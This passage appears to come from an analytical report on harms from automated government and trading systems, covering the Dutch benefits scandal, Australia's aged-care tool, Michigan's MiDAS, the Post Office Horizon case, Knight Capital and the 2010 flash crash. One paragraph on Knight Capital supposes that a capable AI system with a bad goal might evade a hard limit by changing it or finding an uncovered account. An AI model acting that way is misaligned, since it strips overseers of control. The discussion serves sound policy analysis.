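If the two groups had been equally large, a ratio of 8.39 would mean that about 89 of every 100 parents the model selected were of foreign descent. For the CAF investigations, the figure would be about 94, so the manual process was even more skewed than the model. But these ratios aren't adjusted for income or the size of the allowance, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap came from the citizenship question itself. They also don't measure how many families each process affected.

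There is no sound way to divide the victims among the model, the group investigations and other checks, even with the compensation records. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible for redress, explained that parents could qualify for compensation on several grounds at once, and that even a manual search of the files could not reliably isolate a single cause.

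### How a large debt became a fraud label

A parent with a debt to the benefits office could normally ask to repay it in instalments, but the office refused anyone it had marked for "deliberate intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty International, officials assigned this mark by default to parents already labelled as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. Nobody checked what the parent had intended. The thresholds helped staff deal quickly with thousands of requests for repayment plans.

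The €3,000 threshold was a formal rule that needed hardly any software. Combined with the strict recovery rule, it made small faults look like bad faith. The parent who was €180 short owed €11,520, so an official who suspected fraud could apply the second label automatically. The whole sum was then due at once. Even a two-year payment plan would have cost €480 a month, as much as the parent's contribution for the entire year.

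The tax office also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people, called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. Staff in different parts of the tax office could consult it, and officials passed some of its information to other public bodies. A person on the list could be refused a repayment plan or help with restructuring debts, often without knowing they were on it. A wrong entry could therefore do new damage each time another official relied on it.

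The tax office had other systems of this kind. One was a risk analysis system called RAM. The government itself concluded that its use of RAM had broken privacy, security and archiving rules, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted in a 2025 letter, *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'*.

### What the inquiries found

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began its inquiry after a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office might be using data on dual nationality. Its July 2020 report found three violations. The office had kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it did not need, had used citizenship in the risk model, and had used nationality in its searches for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory. It fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for these violations in December 2021 and another €3.7 million over the blacklist in April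 2022, with both fines paid by one part of the state to another.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The report criticised ministers and officials, the parliament that had passed such rigid legislation, and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh reading of it. The cabinet later admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies had already warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people into serious financial trouble.

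A wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), in February 2024. It again found fault with parliament, government and the courts, and warned that another such scandal could happen.

Amnesty International concentrated on the risk model and concluded that it amounted to racial profiling and that its secrecy had left parents unable to defend themselves. It also described an incentive to recover as much as possible, because the money recovered had to cover the cost of the anti-fraud work. The strict rule made this easier, since finding the unpaid €180 would bring in €11,520 instead of €172.80. Amnesty called for a ban on nationality data in such scoring and for compulsory human rights assessments. EU law has since classed software that assesses people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Amnesty did not attribute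 the whole scandal to the algorithm, and called the subject of its report a "small but important" part.

### Victims and redress in 2026

By the end of 2025 the state had assessed the cases of nearly 70,000 parents and recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house of parliament. Of those recognised, 14,805 had failed a quick first check and succeeded only after a full assessment. About 60% of all recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000. The overall average was about €40,400, so payments to the other 40% averaged around €56,000.

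These payments came to just over €1.7 billion, a quarter of the €6.9 billion that the government had spent on redress by then. The rest paid for other costs, including clearing debts, supporting families and children, compensating further damage and running the operation. The total budget is €11.3 billion. Courts had ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

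More than 20,000 parents had claimed compensation for further damage by June 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, one of the bodies handling these claims, was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle at least 675. The foundation had about 7,250 open claims in June, which would take two years to settle at that pace. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government was likely to miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

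The number of recognised victims is also in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, as summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The state had compensated these parents on the assumption that the office had stopped their allowance without writing to them first. Mailing records indicated that it had sent letters to many of them, and government auditors considered the records accurate. Palmen called the NRC account incorrect and incomplete, because the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether the parent replied or how officials treated the case.

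Full recovery could be unfair even after a letter. But a payment from the redress scheme doesn't prove that a parent was falsely accused, because the government chose to give parents the benefit of the doubt. The figure of 43,753 is best read as the number of people the state has agreed to compensate.

The harm to those people varied widely. In a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government said it would not presume further damage where a parent had repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years. Other families lost their homes or broke up. Authorities also took thousands of the victims' children into care. Those children still don't know exactly why, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026), and about 300 of them recently petitioned parliament to have their files reassessed. Without that reassessment, it will be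 hard to tell how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

### What the score did and what the rule did

The interface let the risk model cause some harm by itself. If a high score stopped payments before an official had looked at the file, adding up points was enough to cut off €960 a month from the family in the example. A parent with a correct claim could fall behind on paying the childminder while waiting for the review. The harm threshold was very low for harm of that size. The model also influenced which families came under suspicion, and selecting people partly by citizenship wronged them even if they owed nothing in the end.

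However, a high score led to a demand for a year's allowance only if an official found a fault and applied the strict rule. In the model of harm from error, the rule increased the loss per wrong decision. It raised the example family's debt from €172.80 to €11,520, so it accounts for 98.5% of the debt regardless of how the office selected the file. That share would be lower for families with larger real shortfalls, and no published data allow the same calculation for all the victims.

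The government's criteria for redress also point to what happened after selection. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, assessors looking for bias in an individual case ask whether the office:

- stopped the allowance without an individual assessment
- demanded too wide a range of documents
- ran a zero-tolerance investigation
- failed to ask again when information was incomplete
- cut or refused the allowance over the slightest irregularity

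An official could do all five to a family the model had never scored, which is one reason to doubt that the software was the main cause.

### Why a more accurate score could have done more harm

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 1,000 come from parents who left €180 unpaid, like the parent above, 200 are deliberate fraud, and 8,800 are correct. Officials have time to review 1,000 files, and they catch every fault in the files they review. They could pick the files at random or use a score that finds five times as many incorrect claims as random selection would.

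| Among the 1,000 files reviewed | Picked at random | Picked by the better score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 880 | 400 |
| Claims with €180 unpaid | 100 | 500 |
| Deliberate fraud | 20 | 100 |
| Excess recovered from parents who left €180 unpaid | €1.13 million | €5.67 million |

The better score catches five times as many fraudsters and spares 480 parents with correct claims a pointless review, during which they might have gone without payments. It also exposes 400 more families to ruinous debts because of €180. With proportionate recovery, the 500 families would together repay only the €86,400 they owe. A more accurate score would then have benefited almost everybody except the fraudsters.

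A score aimed at deliberate fraud could have spared most of the families with small faults, even under the strict rule. But developers would have needed reliable examples of parents who had cheated on purpose, and the benefits office had none. It kept no systematic record of its intent label, so the Institute's researchers had to reconstruct the data from officials' notes, and officials had often assigned the label because of the size of the debt. A model trained on those labels would mostly have learned to recognise parents with large debts.

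An AI agent of 2026 could have helped in other ways. It could have read the contract, noticed the missing signature and asked the parent for it the same day, or warned in December that €180 was still due. This would have prevented faults or fixed them before the final settlement, provided the office accepted late corrections. If the €180 was still unpaid at settlement, the agent would have correctly reported that, and under the strict rule the parent would have owed the full €11,520.

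## Decisions that staff cannot change and courts presume correct

People spotted the errors in Robodebt and at the Dutch benefits office early on, but the errors continued for years. In an office run by clerks, several people have a chance to catch a wrong decision before it does lasting harm. An official may notice it while handling the file. If nobody does, the person affected can complain, appeal to a tribunal or go to court, and journalists can report on repeated mistakes. Formalization can disable each of these checks.

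| Check | What it needs | How formalization can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| An official's judgement | Somebody who sees the case and can change the result | Software issues the result, or the rules allow no override |
| A complaint | A person who knows about the decision and can tell what is wrong with it | Notices go to unused online accounts and leave out the calculation |
| An appeal | Time, documents and a reviewer who is free to disagree | Deadlines run automatically, or the reviewer has to apply the same formula |
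| A court | Evidence that the decision was unlawful or the software faulty | Lawmakers put the formula into law, or judges presume that the computer worked |
| Publicity | Many people who realise they have the same problem | Each person sees only their own letter |

Suppose software produces wrong results for 1,000 people, and officials who can change the results catch 500 of them. Of the other 500 people, 200 complain, and the complaints team corrects half of those cases. A tenth of the remaining 400 appeal, and a tribunal finds for 30 of the 40, which leaves 370 errors. Now suppose neither the officials nor the complaints team may change a result. If a tenth of all 1,000 people appeal, with the same success rate, the tribunal hears 100 cases instead of 40 and corrects 75, which leaves 925 errors instead of 370.

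Correcting one case doesn't prevent the next error, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt showed. Letting officials override results can help with both problems. They can correct individual cases, and if they keep changing the same kind of result, a manager who counts the changes can see that the rule is faulty.

Oversight bodies can fail too. According to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Robodebt Royal Commission found it disheartening that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner's office and the office that coordinates government legal services had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

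### Home care in Australia

Australia's Support at Home programme subsidises care that helps older people stay in their own homes. Since November 2025, a person's funding has depended on the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A trained assessor visits or telephones and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, according to the consumer website Aged Care Guide. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority. The news site HelloCare (2025) reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing calls the tool a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not AI. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* also describes a rules-based algorithm.

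The tool combines 11 established measures, and their errors compound, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If each measure were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for 57% of people. The other 43% would have at least one error, but many of those errors would be too small to change the funding level, so the share of people on the wrong level could be much lower.

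In May 2025 the official guide still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, but that option was gone before the launch. Assessors now have to let a result stand even if they think it is clinically wrong. In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", as Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*.

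The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. Recipients could challenge Robodebt in court because its software did not comply with the law. With the IAT, the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. If the assessor recorded a person's answers correctly, that person may have no legal ground to challenge the result, however badly it fits their circumstances.

Another Australian system had the opposite fault. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* reported that in August 2025 the Ombudsman found agencies had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' benefits. The software cancelled payments without anybody considering the job seeker's circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*. The Ombudsman's subtitle, "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't", suggests that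 the software had not been updated to match a change in the law.

Families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the IAT by April 2026, when the Ombudsman began to investigate. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the inquiry covered the complaints but not the algorithm itself. Motor neurone disease can disable a person within months, and the charity MND Australia objected in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that leaving out the algorithm risked missing the central issue. In June the government quietly started its own rapid review. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported on the review and on a man who died after the system had ranked him as a low priority.

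The Aged Care Guide counted 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions after the tool became mandatory. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so 989 is about 0.5% of a year's assessments at that pace. The share may be this low because few results are wrong, or because few frail people have the energy to contest a result or expect a review to change it.

### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

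The Ombudsman, who called the assessment tool a "technological black box", reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors couldn't change results they judged clinically inappropriate, and the published information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

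The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to publish the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

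The department argues in its defence that money for aged care is limited and that a standard tool shares it out consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because funding depends partly on luck if two assessors would give the same person different levels. If assessors could override the tool and gave one person in ten an extra A$10,000 a year, 200,000 assessments would add A$200 million to annual spending, or other people would have to wait longer. But a tool can also be consistently wrong, for instance by placing everybody with a fast-moving disease a level too low. The department could limit the cost of overrides by requiring written reasons, auditing the changes and letting assessors lower levels as well as raise them.

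As evidence of testing, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman's investigation shows that the system lacks a way to correct errors, but it did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) warned that features of the programme were speeding up older people's decline and their admission to hospital or residential care. It listed the IAT alongside co-payments, price increases and over-reliance on hardship processes, so it is hard to say how much of the harm is due to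 the tool. Clinicians could measure how often they disagree with the tool, to within about 3 percentage points, by reassessing about 1,000 randomly chosen people without seeing its results.

The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November 2026 for immediate legislation to allow an override. A route for exceptional cases may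 be enough if the algorithm is wrong for one person in a thousand, but if it is wrong for one in five, most of the people affected won't qualify for review because their circumstances won't be exceptional.

A more capable program would not solve this by itself. The assessor has spoken to the person and can notice things the form leaves out, so every case already involves a much more capable judge than the algorithm, but the law makes the algorithm's answer final.

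### Ten days to answer a fraud questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software make findings of fraud. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could create a discrepancy by averaging a person's earnings, in this case over three months. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud, as a federal appeals court recounted in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019).

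The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 might owe $5,000 plus interest, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many first heard of the finding when the agency began to collect, after the deadline had passed.

The agency stopped issuing fraud findings by software alone in August 2015. By 2017, its staff had gone back and reviewed 62,784 findings.

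| How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 fraud findings made by software alone. A wrong finding means the agency had no basis for calling the claimant a fraudster, though some of these claimants may still have received too much money by mistake. Findings that involved staff were wrong 44% of the time, about half as often, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

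The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. The error rate was 85%, so rereading 100 files in the first month would have revealed the problem. MiDAS ran for 22 months before the agency stopped the automatic findings.

### Courts that trusted the computer

Horizon, the accounting software that the UK's Post Office introduced in 1999, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. It did not make decisions about anybody. Bugs sometimes made it show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office held its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, responsible for making up the difference.

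Horizon had no button for disputing a figure at the end of an accounting period. Subpostmasters had to accept the figure to carry on trading, and could then only phone a helpline. Those who signed off accounts they knew didn't match the cash risked a charge of false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office, which believed it was the victim, brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself.

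English law made these cases easier for prosecutors to win. A 1984 statute had required them to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought that this requirement served no useful purpose, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Judges returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could hardly produce such evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error records. Seema Misra repeatedly asked for more of these records before her trial in 2010. The judge let the trial proceed without them, and Misra went to prison while pregnant.

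The presumption can often be wrong in court even though computers usually add up correctly, because prosecutors bring only the cases in which the figures look bad. Suppose that 10,000 subpostmasters each run one branch. In one month, ten of them steal, and a bug creates false shortfalls at ten other branches. The software is right about 99.9% of the branches, but half of the 20 shortfalls are false, so a court that trusts the figures would convict ten innocent people along with the ten thieves.

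The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Ten years later, in Bates v Post Office (2019), a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. In January 2024 a television drama made the scandal famous, and that publicity led Parliament to quash hundreds more by statute in May, 15 years after the first article.

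Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. It is difficult to write a reform that covers systems like Horizon without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message and breathalyser reading. The government had not changed the law by the end of 2025.

Better accounting software would have had fewer bugs, and a modern AI agent might have quickly traced a false shortfall to its cause. But to help a defendant, the agent would have needed the error records that the subpostmasters couldn't get.

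### Why a quiet record is hard to read

In *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), Niu argues that digital administration makes failures less likely to become public. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but relied on ministers who controlled the documents that reached them. In one story, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and had the officials who disagreed prosecuted. Niu thinks software that filters, ranks and drafts what officials read can gain similar power over them, and that failures may then stay inside the administration.

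Niu tested part of this argument with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu compared each country with itself over time to see whether its score on a United Nations index was related to whether the AI Incident Database listed any incident there the following year. The index runs from 0 to 1 and measures the range and quality of a government's online services. The database is a public collection based on news and investigative reports.

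When a country's index score rose by 0.1, the chance that the database contained any incident fell by about 10 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten countries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. In a second statistical model, the chance also fell, and the result was significant at the 5% level, but that model could use only six countries because the other four had incidents either every year or never. The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people.

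There are other reasons for caution. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the yearly data contain less information than they appear to. The database also covers private companies' AI, and it isn't obvious why better government websites would make news reports of self-driving car crashes less likely. The database can also count a scheme that harms 400,000 people as a single incident, the same as a rude reply from a chatbot.

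Even a precise result would have two explanations, as Niu acknowledges. Suppose a country has 20 AI failures a year and each has a 5% chance of getting into the database. The chance that at least one is recorded is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%

The chance falls to 40% if better administration halves the number of failures to ten, or if the country still has 20 failures but each is only half as likely to come to light. The database would look the same in both cases, although the second country has twice as many failures.

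Niu finds the second explanation plausible and points to Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, both in highly digitized countries. Robodebt is an awkward example, because it continued for almost three years after the first newspaper reports. The problem was more that ministers and officials could withstand the publicity than that there was too little of it. Niu also suggests that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. Horizon makes that doubtful, because human investigators and lawyers pursued subpostmasters for about 15 years.

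Checking a random sample of closed cases can reveal errors even when nobody complains and no journalist takes an interest. Michigan learned how often its software had been wrong only when staff reread the files.

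## Orders sent at machine speed without a limit: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker in Jersey City whose trading, for customers and for itself, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It lost more than $460 million on orders that its software sent in the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012, even though senior staff saw something odd as soon as the stock market opened. The harm happened much faster than in Michigan, where the unemployment agency took 22 months to stop its software from issuing false fraud findings.

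### What an exchange checks

An order router is a program that takes a customer's order, called the parent order, and sends smaller child orders wherever the shares are for sale. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. It counts the shares bought as the exchanges report each purchase, and stops at 1,000.

The exchange's computer reads the stock's name, the number of shares, the price, whether the order is to buy or sell, and a code that identifies the broker. If it finds a matching order, it executes the trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) that a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code. Neither the exchange nor the trader on the other side can tell whether the broker wanted the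 trade, and that trader may already have resold the shares. A correctly formatted order therefore binds the broker even if it makes no commercial sense.

An order can also bind the broker when it contains a false statement. Many of Knight's orders that morning were short sales (sales of shares the firm didn't own). Knight's system wrongly marked them as ordinary sales, and they went through anyway.

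### An old function on the eighth server

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how the failure happened. Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted filled orders to an earlier point in the router's sequence. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Nobody noticed because the function was no longer in use and went untested.

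In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes/no marker on each order. The flag had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

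When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders with no stopping point. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but it did not pass this to the router.

The new code seemed the likely cause, so at one point Knight's staff removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, and further incoming orders then activated it there too.

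The faulty function processed only 212 customer orders. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

| | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Executions (completed trades) | More than 4 million | About 1,500 a second, or 19,000 per customer order |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million | About 1.9 million per customer order |
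| Unwanted positions, bought and sold | About $6.65 billion | About $148 million a minute |
| Loss | More than $460 million | About $10 million a minute, or $115 per execution |

The figure of $10 million a minute, which Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times the next day, is an average. Knight incurred part of the loss only when it got rid of the shares. Its own trading had moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. It had to unwind the positions quickly, and INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, compared the result to a fire sale. Knight first announced a loss of $440 million and later put it at $457.6 million before tax in its annual report, Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*.

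In terms of the model of harm from error, Knight's loss per wrong decision was small. A typical execution involved about 100 shares and lost roughly $100. Nearly all the harm came from the number of executions and the 45 minutes it took to stop them.

### Warnings that could not stop an order

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when some customers' orders for early trading produced an error in the router. An internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight employees, describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. To understand the warning, a reader would also have needed to know that Power Peg should no longer have been on the servers.

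After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, where Knight's systems put trades they couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order, and the unwanted positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, also relied on somebody watching the screen, and it displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. On busy mornings it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Since the 33 Account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these trades were coming from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router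 kept sending orders.

Knight knew how to build an automatic cut-off. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but the router had no similar control.

### A rule that already required limits

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches an exchange if it would put the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. The controls must also catch orders that look like errors or duplicates. Brokers must count orders toward these limits when they send them, before any trade occurs, although they can discount orders that are unlikely to be filled.

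The SEC based its reasoning on the speed of trading programs, which could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. If a program malfunctioned and sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share, a two-minute delay in noticing would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Some firms wanted the rule to cover only "naked" access, in which a broker's customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's code without any checks. The SEC applied it to all brokers with access to an exchange, but expected that brokers doing more traditional business would often need to change little. Knight's failure suggests this expectation was too optimistic, because its router was handling ordinary customers' orders that other brokers had passed on.

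The rule relies on each broker to set its own limits, review its own controls and have its chief executive certify compliance every year. In 2011, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm met the rule. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a Knight trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it kept using data from a weekend test when trading resumed on Monday. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether others could make similar mistakes. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. The law firm WilmerHale noted after the case that the SEC had never issued formal guidance on the rule, which may help explain why Knight's staff disagreed about what their own reviews required.

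Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Firms still break the rule, and *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, lists failure to set reasonable pre-trade limits among its findings. Exchanges also offer brokers a kill switch that cuts off their trading at once. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (March 2026) reported that the New York exchange had widened floor brokers' access to it.

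### What a limit would have saved

Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted position ($460 million ÷ $6.65 billion). If the positions had grown at a steady pace and the loss had stayed in proportion, an automatic limit on them would have had roughly these results:

| Limit on unwanted positions | Time until the limit stops new orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, the 33 Account's limit | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
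| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The first three loss estimates are probably too high, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. The times are less certain, because the fault spread to more servers during the morning.

A limit on the whole firm would have been much harder to set. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report, Knight held $1.64 billion of shares at the end of June and had sold another $1.26 billion short. A limit below $2.9 billion on the two combined would have blocked its normal business. A $3.4 billion limit would have allowed normal business, but a malfunction could still have added $500 million of unwanted shares. Limits on single accounts or programs can be far tighter, and the rule calls for them "where appropriate".

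Knight could have used a simpler check, with no dollar limit, by comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders that entered it. If a customer has asked for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next child order must be a mistake. The SEC named this comparison as one of the controls that Knight lacked.

### Who paid

Nearly all the trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening (Los Angeles Times, 2012). The exchange judged trades by price, so a trade Knight had never intended was valid if its price was close enough to normal. Knight wanted to cancel more trades, but the SEC held to the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the campaign group Better Markets (2012). Cancelling them would have shifted losses to traders who had dealt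 with Knight in good faith. Exchanges have not always been so strict. The brokerage Themis Trading (2013) complained that options exchanges were going to cancel mistaken trades by Goldman Sachs, a much larger firm.

Knight had about $1.5 billion of equity, enough on paper to absorb the loss, but it had only $365 million in cash, and customers and lenders began to lose confidence. On 6 August a group of financial firms invested $400 million in return for stock convertible into about 73% of the company. Knight said it had skipped the usual shareholder vote because the delay could have ruined it (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The share price, which had been as high as $14 almost a year earlier, fell to $2.27 in August, the Associated Press (2012) reported. Getco, one of the investors, merged with Knight the following July.

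Knight said its customers were not harmed, according to The Global Treasurer (2012). Some other traders got worse prices because of Knight's orders, and others got better ones. Much of the $460 million went from Knight's owners to whoever was on the other side of its trades, so society lost much less than that. The people who lost most had invested in a firm that traded for profit, whereas Robodebt's recipients had not chosen to take any risk.

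The loss stayed mostly within one firm because Knight was responsible for every order and had enough capital to cover them. In a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), then SEC chair Mary Schapiro also credited new trading halts in individual stocks. A broker with a tenth of Knight's equity could have sent the same orders through the same kind of connection. It would have run out of capital after losing $150 million, and its creditors and trading partners could have faced the remaining $310 million in losses.

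### A function that could not count

Knight is the clearest case so far of a system getting its reach from the interface, which is the first test. Power Peg's link to an exchange let it commit Knight to billions of dollars of trades, because nobody had to approve an order and payment wasn't due until three business days after a trade. Without that link, it could have repeated itself for years without hurting anybody. The function made no judgement about prices, customers or risk, so the harm threshold for a loss of $460 million was close to zero, provided the system had a broker's code and no limit on its orders.

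The third test is whether a more capable system would have done less harm. In this case it would have, because the fault was in the software rather than in a rule that the institution wanted to apply. But the only ability missing was counting, which Power Peg could do until 2005. A modern AI agent could also have compared the code on the eight servers or read the 97 emails, and might well have prevented the accident.

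A hard limit on orders might have helped more than greater ability during the crisis. Knight's technicians were far more capable than the router, yet they made a plausible but wrong guess and removed the good code, which made matters worse. An AI agent with permission to change the servers could have made the same guess sooner. A hard limit would have stopped the orders whatever had caused them, which is one reason to consider pre-trade limits as a model for AI rules. It would also have stopped a capable system with a bad goal, unless that system could change the limit or find an account that the limit didn't cover.

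## Automated systems reacting to one another: the 2010 flash crash

Knight's loss came from a fault in one firm's software. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, two years earlier, the central program followed its users' instructions, and the crash resulted from how other traders and their programs reacted.

The main official account of the crash is in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a set of documents that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, produced with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The two agencies' staff released their main findings on 30 September 2010.

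### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Share prices had been falling all day, largely because of the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value rises and falls with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The mutual fund company, which Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned.

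The company used a program that was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was completed. According to the staff report, the company had carried out a sale of this size before, using people as well as programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

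| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
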